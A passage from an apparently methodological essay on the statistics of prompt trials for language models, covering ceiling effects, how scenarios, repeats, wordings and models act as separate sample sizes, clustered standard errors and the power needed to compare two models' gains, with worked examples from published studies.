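| Qwen 2.5 | 52.5% → 99.2% | 46.7 | 108 | 5.0% → 98.3% | 93.3 | 1,121 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 61.7% → 70.0% | 8.3 | 1.5 | 23.3% → 40.0% | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% → 87.5% | 12.5 | 2.3 | 50.0% → 75.0% | 25.0 | 3.0 |

The claimed decline is not steady even in the original figures, because GPT-4o-mini has the highest baseline but a larger gain and odds ratio than Qwen 3.5. Shimo also calculated that Qwen 2.5 used 98% of its headroom, Qwen 3.5 used 22% and GPT-4o-mini used 50%. Shimo recognised that a ceiling alone could not explain Qwen 3.5's low figure.

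The right half of the table leaves out three opponents against which every model cooperated in every round under both prompts. One always cooperates, one copies the model's last move, and one cooperates until the model defects. None of them defects unless the model does first, so they never provoke a cooperating model, which is a reason to exclude them regardless of the scores. Excluding them doubles every gain, because they made up half the rounds, but doesn't change the order of the models. The share of headroom used also stays the same, because the models never defected against these opponents.

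Against the opponent that always defects, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o-mini each made 2 cooperative moves out of 20 at baseline. The prompt raised this to 4 for Qwen 3.5 and 5 for GPT-4o-mini. A difference of one move is no evidence that either model responds more.

Only Qwen 2.5 stands out, because it started lower than both other models and finished higher, which makes its gain larger on any scale. Its odds ratio of 108 is very imprecise, though, because it defected only once in 120 rounds with the prompt. A second defection would have roughly halved the ratio.

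The rounds of a game are also not independent. One opponent defects in the first round and then copies the model's last move. If the model cooperates after that first defection, the two can cooperate for the rest of the game, but if it retaliates, many rounds of defection can follow. A difference of 19 moves may therefore come from one early move.

Even if Qwen 2.5 really is more responsive, that doesn't show that responsiveness falls as capability rises. If the two were unrelated, the least capable of three models would still have a one-in-three chance of responding most. The correlation between baseline and gain is −0.75, but with only three models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

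### Removing scores near the ceiling

A much larger study, on model size rather than prompts, shows how researchers can test whether a ceiling has created an interaction. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested models on school mathematics problems in 15 languages. Models did better in languages with more text on the web, and this advantage was smaller for larger models. In an analysis of log-odds, the interaction between model size and the amount of text had a coefficient of −0.265.

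This could have been a ceiling effect, because large models had little room to improve in English. About a quarter of the model-language combinations had scores above 90%. Log-odds stretch the top of the scale, but they don't fully solve the problem if even the best possible model would still fail sometimes, for example because a question is faulty. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the highest scores. The table counts a model twice if they tested it both with and without reasoning.

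| Data kept | Models | Scores above 90% | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 46 | 171 | −0.265 |
| Only individual scores of 90% or less | 45 | 0 | −0.245 |
| Only models below 95% in English | 29 | 12 | −0.205 |
| Only models below 90% in English | 20 | 0 | −0.188 |

They conclude that the ceiling accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the original coefficient and that the rest reflects a real relationship. They give less weight to the analysis that drops individual scores, because selecting data by outcome biases the result.

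Dropping whole models is better, but it still selects on an outcome, the English score. A large model stays in the analysis only if it does unusually badly in English, and such models tend to have a small gap between English and other languages. The only remaining models with more than 13 billion parameters were Apertus-70B, which scored 22.7% in English and averaged 58.5% in the other languages, and EuroLLM-22B, which scored 63.0% in English and averaged 50.1% in the others. They may have helped keep the coefficient negative, so the remaining −0.188 may still be biased. Selecting models by size or by their scores on a separate set of English questions would reduce the problem only if the selection didn't again favour large models that are weak in English.

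The same study includes a comparison closer to a prompt trial, because some of its models can answer with or without a reasoning step. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that reasoning helped larger models less. The ceiling check could not be applied to this result, because only three models with both settings scored below 90% in English. The Qwen3 models' scores, averaged over the 15 languages, show how much the result depends on the scale.

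| Parameters | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain (points) | Errors removed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 23.5% | 46.2% | 22.7 | 30% | 2.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 57.4% | 75.4% | 18.0 | 42% | 2.3 |
| 4 billion | 80.7% | 87.6% | 6.9 | 36% | 1.7 |
| 8 billion | 85.1% | 89.8% | 4.7 | 32% | 1.5 |
| 14 billion | 89.4% | 91.7% | 2.3 | 22% | 1.3 |
| 32 billion | 90.9% | 93.1% | 2.2 | 24% | 1.4 |

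From the smallest model to the largest, the gain in points falls to about a tenth of its value and the odds ratio to about half. The share of errors removed rises and then falls, but changes much less overall. Each score comes from 30,000 responses, so random variation between responses has little effect. But every larger model scores higher than every smaller one in both settings, so a change of measurement scale could remove all of these differences. Reasoning adds fewer correct answers for the larger models, but whether they are less responsive to it depends on the measurement scale.

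### Was GPT-5.1 near the floor?

Szeider gave models a tool that claimed to relieve strain but did nothing. After the models used it, GPT-5.1's ratings of its own strain fell much less than the other models' ratings did. Szeider attributes this to a floor effect, since GPT-5.1's ratings were already low.

A different rating scale could remove the difference between GPT-5.1's response and the other models', because GPT-5.1's average was lower both before and after. It fell from 2.08 to 1.72 at the next call, while Opus 4.5's fell from 4.00 to 2.55 and the other two models' averages stayed above 3. A floor effect is therefore possible, but the ratings alone can't confirm it. GPT-5.1's extra drop after the relief tool, compared with the neutral tool, was not significant (0.27 points, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.62). Its ratings were already close to the floor, so this is weak evidence that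 it didn't respond.

Shared error is a concern for all four models, because the rating at the moment of use is both the baseline and part of the change. If a model uses the tool when its rating is unusually high, the next rating will tend to be lower even if the tool has no effect. Szeider responds that the models also controlled when they used the neutral tool, yet their ratings fell less after it. This comparison reduces the concern, but only the relief tool's description included an invitation to use it when strain was elevated, so models may have used it more often at high ratings.

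One result fits the floor explanation less well. When the tool's description was neutral and only its reply mentioned relief, GPT-5.1's ratings did not change over 25 uses. The other models' ratings fell by 0.63 to 1.61 points, or 46% to 106% of their drop with the full relief wording. At the same proportions, GPT-5.1's ratings would have fallen by about 0.17 to 0.40 points. The interval for its actual change includes drops of up to 0.25 points, so a small response remains possible.

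Changes over a whole session are a better test because they don't depend on the rating at the moment of use. Szeider compared the average rating in the first 10 calls with the average from the 41st call onwards.

| Model | Rise with neutral tool | Rise with relief tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.74 | 0.47 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.60 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
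| Grok 4 | 2.78 | 1.26 | 1.52 |

By this measure, GPT-5.1 responded more than Opus or Gemini. Its ratings rose substantially in the runs with the neutral tool, so the relief tool could make a difference. This favours the floor explanation over the idea that GPT-5.1 is hard to influence. The evidence is not conclusive, because each average comes from only ten runs and Szeider gives no intervals for these changes. Models that used the relief tool more often also had fewer failed submissions, which could have kept their ratings down regardless of the tool's wording.

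## Scenarios, repeats, wordings and models as sample sizes

Szeider ran each of four models ten times with each version of the tool, but every run used the same task. More runs would give a more precise estimate of how those models rate their strain on that task, but finding out whether the pattern holds more widely would require other tasks, other descriptions of the tool and other models.

A prompt trial has four sample sizes, and each supports a different generalisation.

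| Sample | What a larger number makes more certain |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | Whether the gain extends to other situations of the same kind |
| Repeats | How often the model responds well to these exact inputs |
| Wordings | Whether other phrasings of the instruction would work too |
| Models | Whether other models would respond in the same way |

A trial with 20 scenarios, 5 repeats, 3 wordings and 4 models collects 1,200 responses to the intervention. Calling this a sample of 1,200 would be misleading, because the sample size is only three for claims about other wordings and four for claims about other models.

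### Variation between scenarios and within them

A model's average score depends partly on which scenarios the researcher happened to choose and partly on which responses the model happened to give. Miller separates the two. With n scenarios and K repeats of each, the variance of the average score is

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K]/n.

Here x is a scenario's true pass rate, and Var(x) is the variance of that rate across scenarios. The variance between responses to the same scenario is σ², which equals x(1 − x) for a pass-or-fail score, and E(σ²) is its average over scenarios. Adding scenarios shrinks both terms, but adding repeats shrinks only the E(σ²) term.

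Miller illustrates this with scenarios whose true pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Var(x) is then 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. Two repeats cut the variance of the score by a third compared with one, and four repeats cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, so the confidence interval can become at most 42% narrower.

On real tasks, repeats may help much less. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five attempts at each problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, which left little random variation for repeats to average out. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Zhou and colleagues used a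 low temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it, so repeats could help more at higher temperatures.

Lowering the temperature to make responses more consistent is not a good substitute for repeats. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test with the same even spread of pass rates. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every pass rate becomes either 0% or 100%. This removes the random variation within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. The score is no more precise than before with one response per question, and repeats can no longer improve it. The researcher is also now testing the model at a setting that users may never encounter.

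### How many scenarios a gain needs

Miller's sample-size formula compares two models on the same questions. It works equally well for one model under two prompts:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₀²/K₀ + σ₁²/K₁)/δ².

The minimum detectable effect, δ, is the smallest true gain that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting at a 5% significance level. The constants 0.84 and 1.96 correspond to that power and significance level. σ₀² and σ₁² are the average random variation under the control prompt and the intervention, and K₀ and K₁ are the numbers of repeats.

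The remaining term, ω², is the variance of the true gain across scenarios. It is zero if the instruction raises the pass rate by the same number of points in every scenario, and large if the instruction raises it a lot in some scenarios but leaves it unchanged or lowers it in others.

Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable effect for a trial of a given size:

δ = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ₀²/K₀ + σ₁²/K₁)/n].

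In Miller's first example, where ω² is 1/9 and there is no random variation within questions, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. Another example has 198 questions, the same ω², and random variation within questions of 1/6 for each model. Increasing the repeats from 1 to 10 reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points (the formula gives 13.3 and 7.6). Even unlimited repeats would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

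Miller derives the value of 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, but that correlation gives 1/12. A value of 1/9 requires a correlation of one third. With 1/12, the first example would need 727 questions instead of 969. All of these variances are invented, so the mistake doesn't affect the method, and the calculations below keep 1/9.

Suppose a researcher can collect at most 60 responses per prompt. The table uses Miller's variances to show how the minimum detectable effect depends on how the researcher divides those responses.

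| Scenarios | Repeats per prompt | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 24 points |
| 30 | 2 | 27 points |
| 20 | 3 | 30 points |
| 6 | 10 | 43 points |
| 3 | 20 | 58 points |

Every row uses the same number of responses, but the smallest detectable effect is more than twice as large with 3 scenarios as with 60. Even with unlimited repeats, the minimum for 3 scenarios would be 54 points, because three scenarios give little information about how much the gain varies across the others. With so few scenarios, the true minimum is higher than the table shows, because the formula assumes a large number of them.

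The size of this penalty depends on ω². A model may do badly on much the same scenarios under both prompts, so ω² could be smaller than it would be for two different models. If the true pass rates under the two prompts had a correlation of 0.8, ω² would be 1/30. The minimum detectable effect would then be 22 points with 60 scenarios and 36 points with 3. The two designs are equally good only if the gain is the same in every scenario.

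Real variances can also be much smaller than Miller's. With 99 problems and five attempts per prompt, the minimum detectable effect is about 12 points using Miller's values, but Zhou and colleagues put it at about 5 points for their own data. Their two prompts differed only in how detailed the instructions were, so an honesty instruction might have much more uneven effects.

A researcher can estimate the variances from a pilot. The standard error of the average gain is the standard deviation of the scenarios' gains divided by √n, and it already includes both kinds of variation. Separating them requires at least two repeats because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, a design with a single run can't measure random noise. In Zhou and colleagues' data, two or three repeats were enough for a useful estimate.

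Repeats make more sense when good scenarios are expensive to write. Zhou and colleagues derive the most efficient number of repeats for a single score. The same reasoning applied to a gain gives

K = √[(σ₀² + σ₁²)cₛ/(2ω²cᵣ)],

where cₛ is the cost of writing and checking a scenario and cᵣ is the cost of generating and judging a response. If a scenario costs as much as 20 responses, Miller's variances give about five repeats per prompt. If the scenarios already exist and cost nothing, one repeat is best.

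### Why pooled repeats give false confidence

With Miller's variances and an average pass rate of 50%, the standard error of the gain from 20 repeats of each of 3 scenarios is about 21 points. Treating the repeats as 60 independent observations would give about 9 points. If the instruction had no average effect across all possible scenarios, a test using the smaller figure would still report a significant gain or loss almost 40% of the time, instead of 5%.

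The right standard error depends on which scenarios the result is meant to cover. If a developer cares only about three particular situations, such as three standard conversations about self-harm, those scenarios are the whole population of interest. ω² then drops out of the formula, and 20 repeats of each scenario can detect an average change of about 21 points. NIST, the US standards agency, draws a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy, which applies to a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which applies to a wider population of similar questions.

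When Zhou and colleagues pooled all 495 attempts by each model, the typical interval was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for a claim about the same 99 problems. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

Scenarios can be related to each other in the same way as repeats. A researcher might write 20 honesty scenarios by inventing four situations and changing the names and details to make five versions of each. Clustered standard errors allow for this by treating each situation as a group. For gains gᵢ with an average of ḡ, the formula is

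(1/n) × √[Σ(sum of gᵢ − ḡ within each group)²],

where the outer sum runs over the groups.

Suppose the instruction raises the pass rate by 40 points in every version of two situations and has no effect in the other two. The average gain is 20 points. Treating the 20 scenarios as independent gives a standard error of 4.6 points, but the clustered formula gives 10. If the scenarios in a group had nothing in common, the two calculations would give similar answers.

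Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much scores vary when questions come from only a few sources. The experiment used mathematics templates that each generate different versions of a problem. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With 100 problems from 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, so two such draws could easily produce scores 10 points apart for the same model.

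A standard approximation for this loss is the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of problems per source and r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between sources. Dividing the number of problems by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent ones. Qiu estimated r at 0.74. If honesty scenarios were equally alike, five versions of each of four situations would be worth only about five independent scenarios.

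Some sources matter less. Tasks from the same software repository in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, had a typical r of only about 0.03. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of from the whole benchmark raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Qiu also warns that r depends on both the model and the benchmark, so an r measured on one model may not apply to another. For a prompt trial, the relevant r is the r of the gains, which could be higher or lower than the r of the scores.

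Clustered methods are unreliable when a trial has very few sources. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty from the 10 templates in each sample, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time. A sample from just one source holds no information about differences between sources. Qiu's solution is to estimate those differences from earlier results or a separate pilot.

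Researchers may not notice that their scenarios are related. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts in four security tests by meaning and estimated that the usual count overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The method assumes that a model has the same success rate on every prompt in a group, and the two models in the study were small and old, so the factors may not apply to current models. Checking a scenario set for near-duplicates is still worthwhile.

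### A pilot with 26 rewordings and two or three prompts

A 2026 pilot by participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, shows how the four sample sizes can trade off against each other. The participants examined whether rephrasing an alignment evaluation changes its results. In five days, and for about $80 in model costs, they tested 14 models on honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy. They used a language model to write 26 variations of the user's messages, including versions with typos, changes of tone and hypothetical framings.

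The pilot had only two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy. Each model answered every base prompt 20 times in its original form and 4 times in each variation. The participants kept the set small so that they could run enough repeats to measure random variation.

Many models scored close to 0 or 1 on the original prompts, so their scores could move in only one direction. The effects of the variations differed across models and evaluations. The results did not support the participants' expectations that larger models would be less sensitive to rewording, or that deeper changes to a prompt would have larger effects.

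This design could show that rewording a particular prompt changes a model's behaviour. On sycophancy, almost every model's score changed more when the prompt was reworded than when it was repeated unchanged. That is some evidence of a real effect, as long as both comparisons averaged the same number of responses. An average of 4 responses varies more than an average of 20, so the effect of rewording would look larger than it is if the reworded prompts' scores averaged fewer responses.

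The pilot could not show how rewording affects honesty evaluations in general. With Miller's variances, two prompts and this number of repeats, a rewording would have to change one model's honesty score by about 80 points for the pilot to detect it reliably, or by about 44 points if the claim covered only those two prompts. Averaging over 14 models reduces the random variation, but every model faced the same two prompts, so anything unusual about them affects the whole average.

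The inconsistent results are therefore only weak evidence against a modest but consistent effect of rewording.

The variation that stood out, presenting the situation as hypothetical, increased sycophancy, though less in more capable models. However, the pilot had 1,092 combinations of variation, model and evaluation, and about 55 would look significant by chance if all were tested at the 5% level. The participants acknowledged the risk of picking out one result and noted that a few weaker Llama models seemed to account for most of the relationship with capability.

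Each model gave 248 responses in the honesty evaluation. The same number of responses could have covered one rewording of 124 different prompts, with a minimum detectable effect of about 17 points. That design would have measured the effect of that one rewording much more precisely, but it would not have tested the other 25 variations.

### One wording is a sample of one

A trial of a single prompt can support the claim that this prompt makes a model more honest, but not that honesty prompts in general do, since another researcher would have worded the instruction differently.

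Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula that divides each source of variance by its own sample size. For the average gain over n scenarios and V wordings, the main terms are

ω²/n + τ²/V,

where τ² is the variance of the true gain from one wording to another. The remaining terms also shrink as the number of scenarios grows, but τ²/V does not.

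Suppose the gains from different honesty instructions have a standard deviation of 8 points. Even with a million scenarios, a trial with one wording can estimate the average gain at best to within about 16 points either way. Four wordings would reduce that to about 8 points. A trial with one wording also can't estimate the standard deviation between wordings, so its published interval will omit this uncertainty.

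The following studies measured how rewording changes accuracy, and their results vary widely. None measured τ for instructions about honesty or sycophancy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from popular benchmarks without changing their meaning. In the worst case for each model, changes such as typos and altered spacing lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points, averaged over six benchmarks. Paraphrases usually had much smaller effects. The worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, but by 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

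Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to these alterations. They ran each version only once, so this share includes random variation and is an upper limit. They also found that a single alteration changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases, although closely matched models can swap ranks after a very small change.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, tested 15 open models with 100 prompt templates on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The template made relatively little difference to scores averaged over all subjects, but within a single subject the best and worst templates typically differed by about 10 points. Two templates picked at random would usually differ by much less. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 10-point range across 100 templates corresponds to a standard deviation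 of only about 2 points, and some of that variation is noise.

Messing also found that wording mattered little on MMLU. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, and the terms involving wording made up 2.7% of the variance. In a safety evaluation, the wording of the judge's instructions by itself contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, while the choice of judge contributed 43.8%. Some trials would therefore benefit more from a second judge than from a second wording.

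These results don't justify testing only one honesty instruction. Two honesty instructions can ask for subtly different things, such as admitting uncertainty or correcting the user's mistakes, so their effects could differ more than those of two phrasings of a multiple-choice question, which share the same correct answer.

Maia Polo and colleagues also found no set of templates that worked best across models. If the same is true of honesty instructions, a trial with one wording may favour whichever model that wording suits.

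A researcher can test several wordings without collecting more responses. With 60 scenarios, for example, they could write five versions of an instruction and randomly assign 12 scenarios to each. The average gain would then cover five wordings with the same 60 responses, though 12 scenarios per wording would be too few to show which wording is best.

Maia Polo and colleagues test only a small share of all combinations of template and question, and use a statistical model to predict the results for the rest. On MMLU, they estimated how scores varied over 100 templates with about as much computation as evaluating two templates in full.

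The wordings still have to be versions of the same intervention. Messing requires them to keep the task, answer format and level of reasoning constant, since otherwise the trial mixes differences in phrasing with differences in what the model has to do. If possible, the wordings should also come from more than one source. Five paraphrases from the same language model may resemble each other, as Qiu's template problems did, and five people writing independently would probably cover more of the ways a developer might phrase the instruction.

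### What a handful of models can show

Most prompt trials test a few models that the researcher chose because they are popular, cheap or easy to access. Messing treats models as fixed for this reason. The results describe the models tested and don't necessarily apply to others.

Suppose an instruction helps all five models in a trial. Even if the five were a random sample of independent models, and the trial measured each gain perfectly, the instruction might help as few as 55% of all models. That is the lower limit at 95% confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. With three models, the limit would be 37%.

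Estimating how much models differ is harder still. *Ask Which, Not How Good* explains that an estimate of the variance between systems has one fewer degree of freedom (independent piece of information) than there are systems. Three models therefore give two degrees of freedom, however many responses each one produces. If the models' true gains follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times it.

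Models are rarely independent either. Versions from the same developer may share training data, methods and even weights, so they could respond alike for reasons that don't apply to other developers' models. The design effect applies here too, with developers or model families in place of templates. For example, a trial with two GPT models, two Claude models and one Gemini model covers only three families.

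In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) show how to take model families into account. They tested 41 open models from twelve families in six economic games and scored behaviour from 0 (best for the group) to 1 (individually strategic). Their statistical model groups the language models by family. The standard deviation between families was 0.084 after allowing for size and several other factors. A tenfold increase in size changed the score by only 0.058.

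The study had 89,475 observations but only 41 models. Because size varies only between models, the large number of observations did little to narrow the 95% interval for the effect of size, which ran from 0.016 to 0.099. A prompt that asked models to consider what other players were thinking had an effect of 0.035, with a much narrower interval of 0.030 to 0.040, because the researchers could compare each model with and without the prompt.

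However, the narrow interval does not show that the prompt would have the same effect on a new model. According to its published description, the analysis gives each family and model its own baseline but uses a single prompt effect for all of them. To generalise to other models, the analysis would also need to let the prompt's effect vary between models and families. The interval would then reflect how consistent the effect was across the twelve families, and would probably be wider.

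A researcher who can test only five models can learn more about models in general by choosing one from each of five developers than by choosing five versions from one developer. Closely related models are more useful for other purposes, such as checking whether a prompt still works after an update. In both cases, the results apply most directly to the versions tested, since a developer may train its next model differently.

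## The sample needed to compare two models

A trial large enough to show that an instruction works on one model may be far too small to show that it works better on that model than on another. This is true even if the conclusions are only about those two models, because the comparison depends on four scores instead of two, each with its own random error.

### Significant for one model but not for the other

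A gain can be significant on one model and not on another even though the two gains do not differ significantly, as the pilot's percentages showed for 60 scenarios per model. Overlooking this is a common mistake. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, point out that two results may not differ significantly even when one p-value is far below 5% and the other is far above it.

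Gelman gives an extreme case in a blog post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). Suppose an instruction's effect has a p-value of 0.005 on one model and 0.2 on another. Most researchers would call the first result very strong and dismiss the second. These p-values correspond to gains of 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors. If both gains have the same standard error, they differ by 1.53 standard errors, but the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large. The difference is therefore only 1.08 times its own standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.28.

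Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, looked for this mistake in 513 articles from five leading journals. They found it in 79 articles and the correct test in 78. They thought most of the errors might not have serious consequences, but that some could contribute substantially to an article's main conclusions.

Testing each model separately can also miss a real difference between them. Suppose an instruction raises one model's score by 15 points and lowers another's by 15, and each change has a standard error of 10 points. Neither change is significant (p = 0.13), but the 30-point difference between them is (p = 0.03).

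### Testing the difference of gains

The correct test subtracts one gain from the other. If x₀ and x₁ are X's scores under the control prompt and the instruction, and y₀ and y₁ are Y's, the difference of gains is

D = (x₁ − x₀) − (y₁ − y₀).

Each combination of model and prompt is a cell. If every cell has n independent responses, the variance of D is the sum of the variances of the four scores:

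Var(D) = [x₀(1 − x₀) + x₁(1 − x₁) + y₀(1 − y₀) + y₁(1 − y₁)]/n.

The variances add even though D subtracts some of the scores, because an error in any score moves D.

In the pilot, the four terms in the brackets are 0.25, 0.21, 0.09 and 0.0475, which add up to 0.5975. With 20 responses per cell, D has a standard error of 17.3 points. The observed difference of 15 points is less than one standard error from zero (p = 0.39), and its 95% interval runs from −19 to 49 points.

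To plan a larger study, the researcher has to assume what the true difference is. Suppose the pilot's rates happen to be exactly right. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the number of responses per cell is

n = 2.8² × 0.5975/0.15²,

or 209 when the calculation uses the unrounded constant. The same method gives the other numbers in the table.

| Claim | Assumed true size | Responses per cell for 80% power | Total responses | Power with 20 per cell |
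|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction helps X | 20 points | 91 | 182 | 26% |
| The instruction helps Y | 5 points | 432 | 864 | 9% |
| It helps X more than Y, in points | 15 points | 209 | 836 | 14% |
| It helps X more than Y, in log-odds | 0.10 | About 32,000 | About 128,000 | 5% |

It takes over four times as many responses to show that the instruction helps X more than Y as it does to show that it helps X. Showing that it helps Y takes even more, because Y's gain is so small. X's two scores account for 77% of the variance of D, so a researcher who can collect a few extra responses would reduce that variance more by collecting them from X.

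The last row compares the two log odds ratios, 0.85 and 0.75. On this scale each cell contributes 1/[np(1 − p)] to the variance, where p is the cell's score, so Y's scores near the ceiling contribute most of the uncertainty. But the required sample is enormous mainly because the two effects are almost equal in log-odds. Changing the scale can remove the difference between X and Y, so a researcher has to choose the scale before calculating the sample size.

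A researcher without pilot data can set p(1 − p) to its maximum, 0.25. This gives conservative estimates of the smallest effects a trial could detect with 80% power.

| Responses per cell | Gain on one model | Difference between two models' gains |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 points | 63 points |
| 50 | 28 points | 40 points |
| 100 | 20 points | 28 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 20 points |
| 500 | 9 points | 13 points |
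| 1,000 | 6 points | 9 points |

### How much matched scenarios save

These calculations treat all responses as unrelated. Working with the change in each scenario often reduces the sample considerably.

Suppose X improves in 25% of scenarios, gets worse in 5%, and gives the same result in the rest. The average gain is still 20 points. The variance of the change per scenario is 0.25 + 0.05 − 0.20² = 0.26, compared with 0.46 for unrelated responses. X then needs about 51 scenarios instead of 91. The usual planning formula for McNemar's test gives about 57.

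Measuring changes within each scenario also reduces the sample needed to compare the two models' gains. For each scenario, the researcher subtracts Y's change from X's, then tests whether the average difference is zero. If Y improves in 7% of scenarios and gets worse in 2%, its changes have a variance of 0.0875. When the two models' changes are unrelated, their variances add up to 0.3475, and the trial needs about 122 scenarios instead of 209. If the instruction tends to help both models in the same scenarios, with a correlation of 0.3 between their changes, about 90 are enough.

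The saving disappears if a model's results under the two prompts are uncorrelated, because the variance is then the same as before. Miller's formula accounts for this correlation and for repeated responses. It also works for a difference of gains if the researcher replaces the variance of one model's gain with the variance of the difference.

### Why a difference can need 16 times the sample

Gelman proposed a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). It compares the difference between the two models' gains with the main effect, here the average gain over both models.

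Suppose N responses are split evenly over the four cells and each response has a standard deviation of σ. The average gain compares N/2 responses under one prompt with N/2 under the other, so its standard error is

√[σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)] = 2σ/√N.

The difference of gains combines four averages of N/4 responses each, so its standard error is

√[4 × σ²/(N/4)] = 4σ/√N,

which is twice as large. If the difference is also half the size of the average gain, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many responses to detect the difference with the same power.

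A trial with 80% power to detect the average gain would then have only 10% power to detect the difference. Estimates that reached significance would also be more than three times too large on average, at 2.4 standard errors when the true difference is 0.7.

The number 16 depends heavily on the assumption that the difference is half the average gain. The table shows other cases from Gelman's 2023 follow-up, along with the pilot.

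| Gain on one model | Gain on the other | Average gain | Difference | Sample needed for the difference, relative to the average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| 5 (Y) | 20 (X) | 12.5 | 15 | 2.8 times |

The rule also assumes equal numbers of responses and equal variances in the four cells. Gelman considers an interaction half the size of the main effect a reasonable starting point for studies of people, such as a study of a treatment that works somewhat better for women than for men. Language models can differ from each other by more than that. With the two reductions in sycophancy from *FIGS* (57.0 and 24.3 points), the multiple would be about 6.

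Many researchers test an instruction on one model, X, and later add a second, Y. The research-methods blog Data Colada gives figures for this situation. If the instruction works on X but does nothing for Y, the difference between their gains equals X's gain but has twice the variance, so the new trial needs twice as many responses per cell. With the same number per cell as before, power would fall from the original 80% to 51%. If Y's gain is 70% smaller than X's, the new trial needs four times as many responses per cell. It also has twice as many cells, so an original total of 100 responses would have to grow to 800.

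### Minimum detectable effects in published benchmarks

Until recently, research on language models paid little attention to statistical power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the minimum detectable effect for tasks in GLUE, a set of language tests then used to compare models. On three of the tasks, typical claimed improvements were too small to detect reliably. The smallest task, WNLI, had 147 questions and could reliably detect only improvements of at least 5.3 percentage points, while the average claimed improvement was 1.7. Card and colleagues predicted that only 46% of the published comparisons they examined had adequate power.

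The paper's method of calculating power by simulation is still useful, though its models are long out of date, and it suits complicated designs better than a formula. To plan a comparison of two models' gains, a researcher would choose plausible true rates for the four cells and decide how much scenarios vary. A program then generates thousands of simulated trials and runs the planned test on each. Power is the share of trials that show a significant difference in the right direction. The simulation can also include matched scenarios, repeats, related scenarios and an imperfect judge. Card and colleagues recommend trying a range of assumptions, because the accuracy of a power calculation depends on the effect size and variances assumed.

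Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) published minimum detectable effects for MedHELM, a collection of 35 medical benchmarks on which they compared nine models. For each benchmark, they calculated the minimum detectable effect for every pair of models, using a formula equivalent to Miller's, and averaged the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages ranged from 0.007 for summarizing medical conversations to 0.092 for detecting racial bias.

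A benchmark can therefore be precise enough to detect a one-point difference on one task but miss a nine-point difference on another. Bedi and colleagues say that these minimum detectable effects support the significance of the differences they found between models. But a minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference a benchmark can reliably detect, so each observed difference still needs its own interval or test.

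These minimum detectable effects also apply to a comparison of two models under one prompt. To compare how the models respond to an instruction, a researcher would have to measure the difference between them with and without it. If those two differences vary equally from question to question and are unrelated, the minimum detectable effects would be √2 times as large, or about 0.010 to 0.130. They would be smaller than this if the models differed in the same way on the same questions under both prompts.

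### Comparing many models

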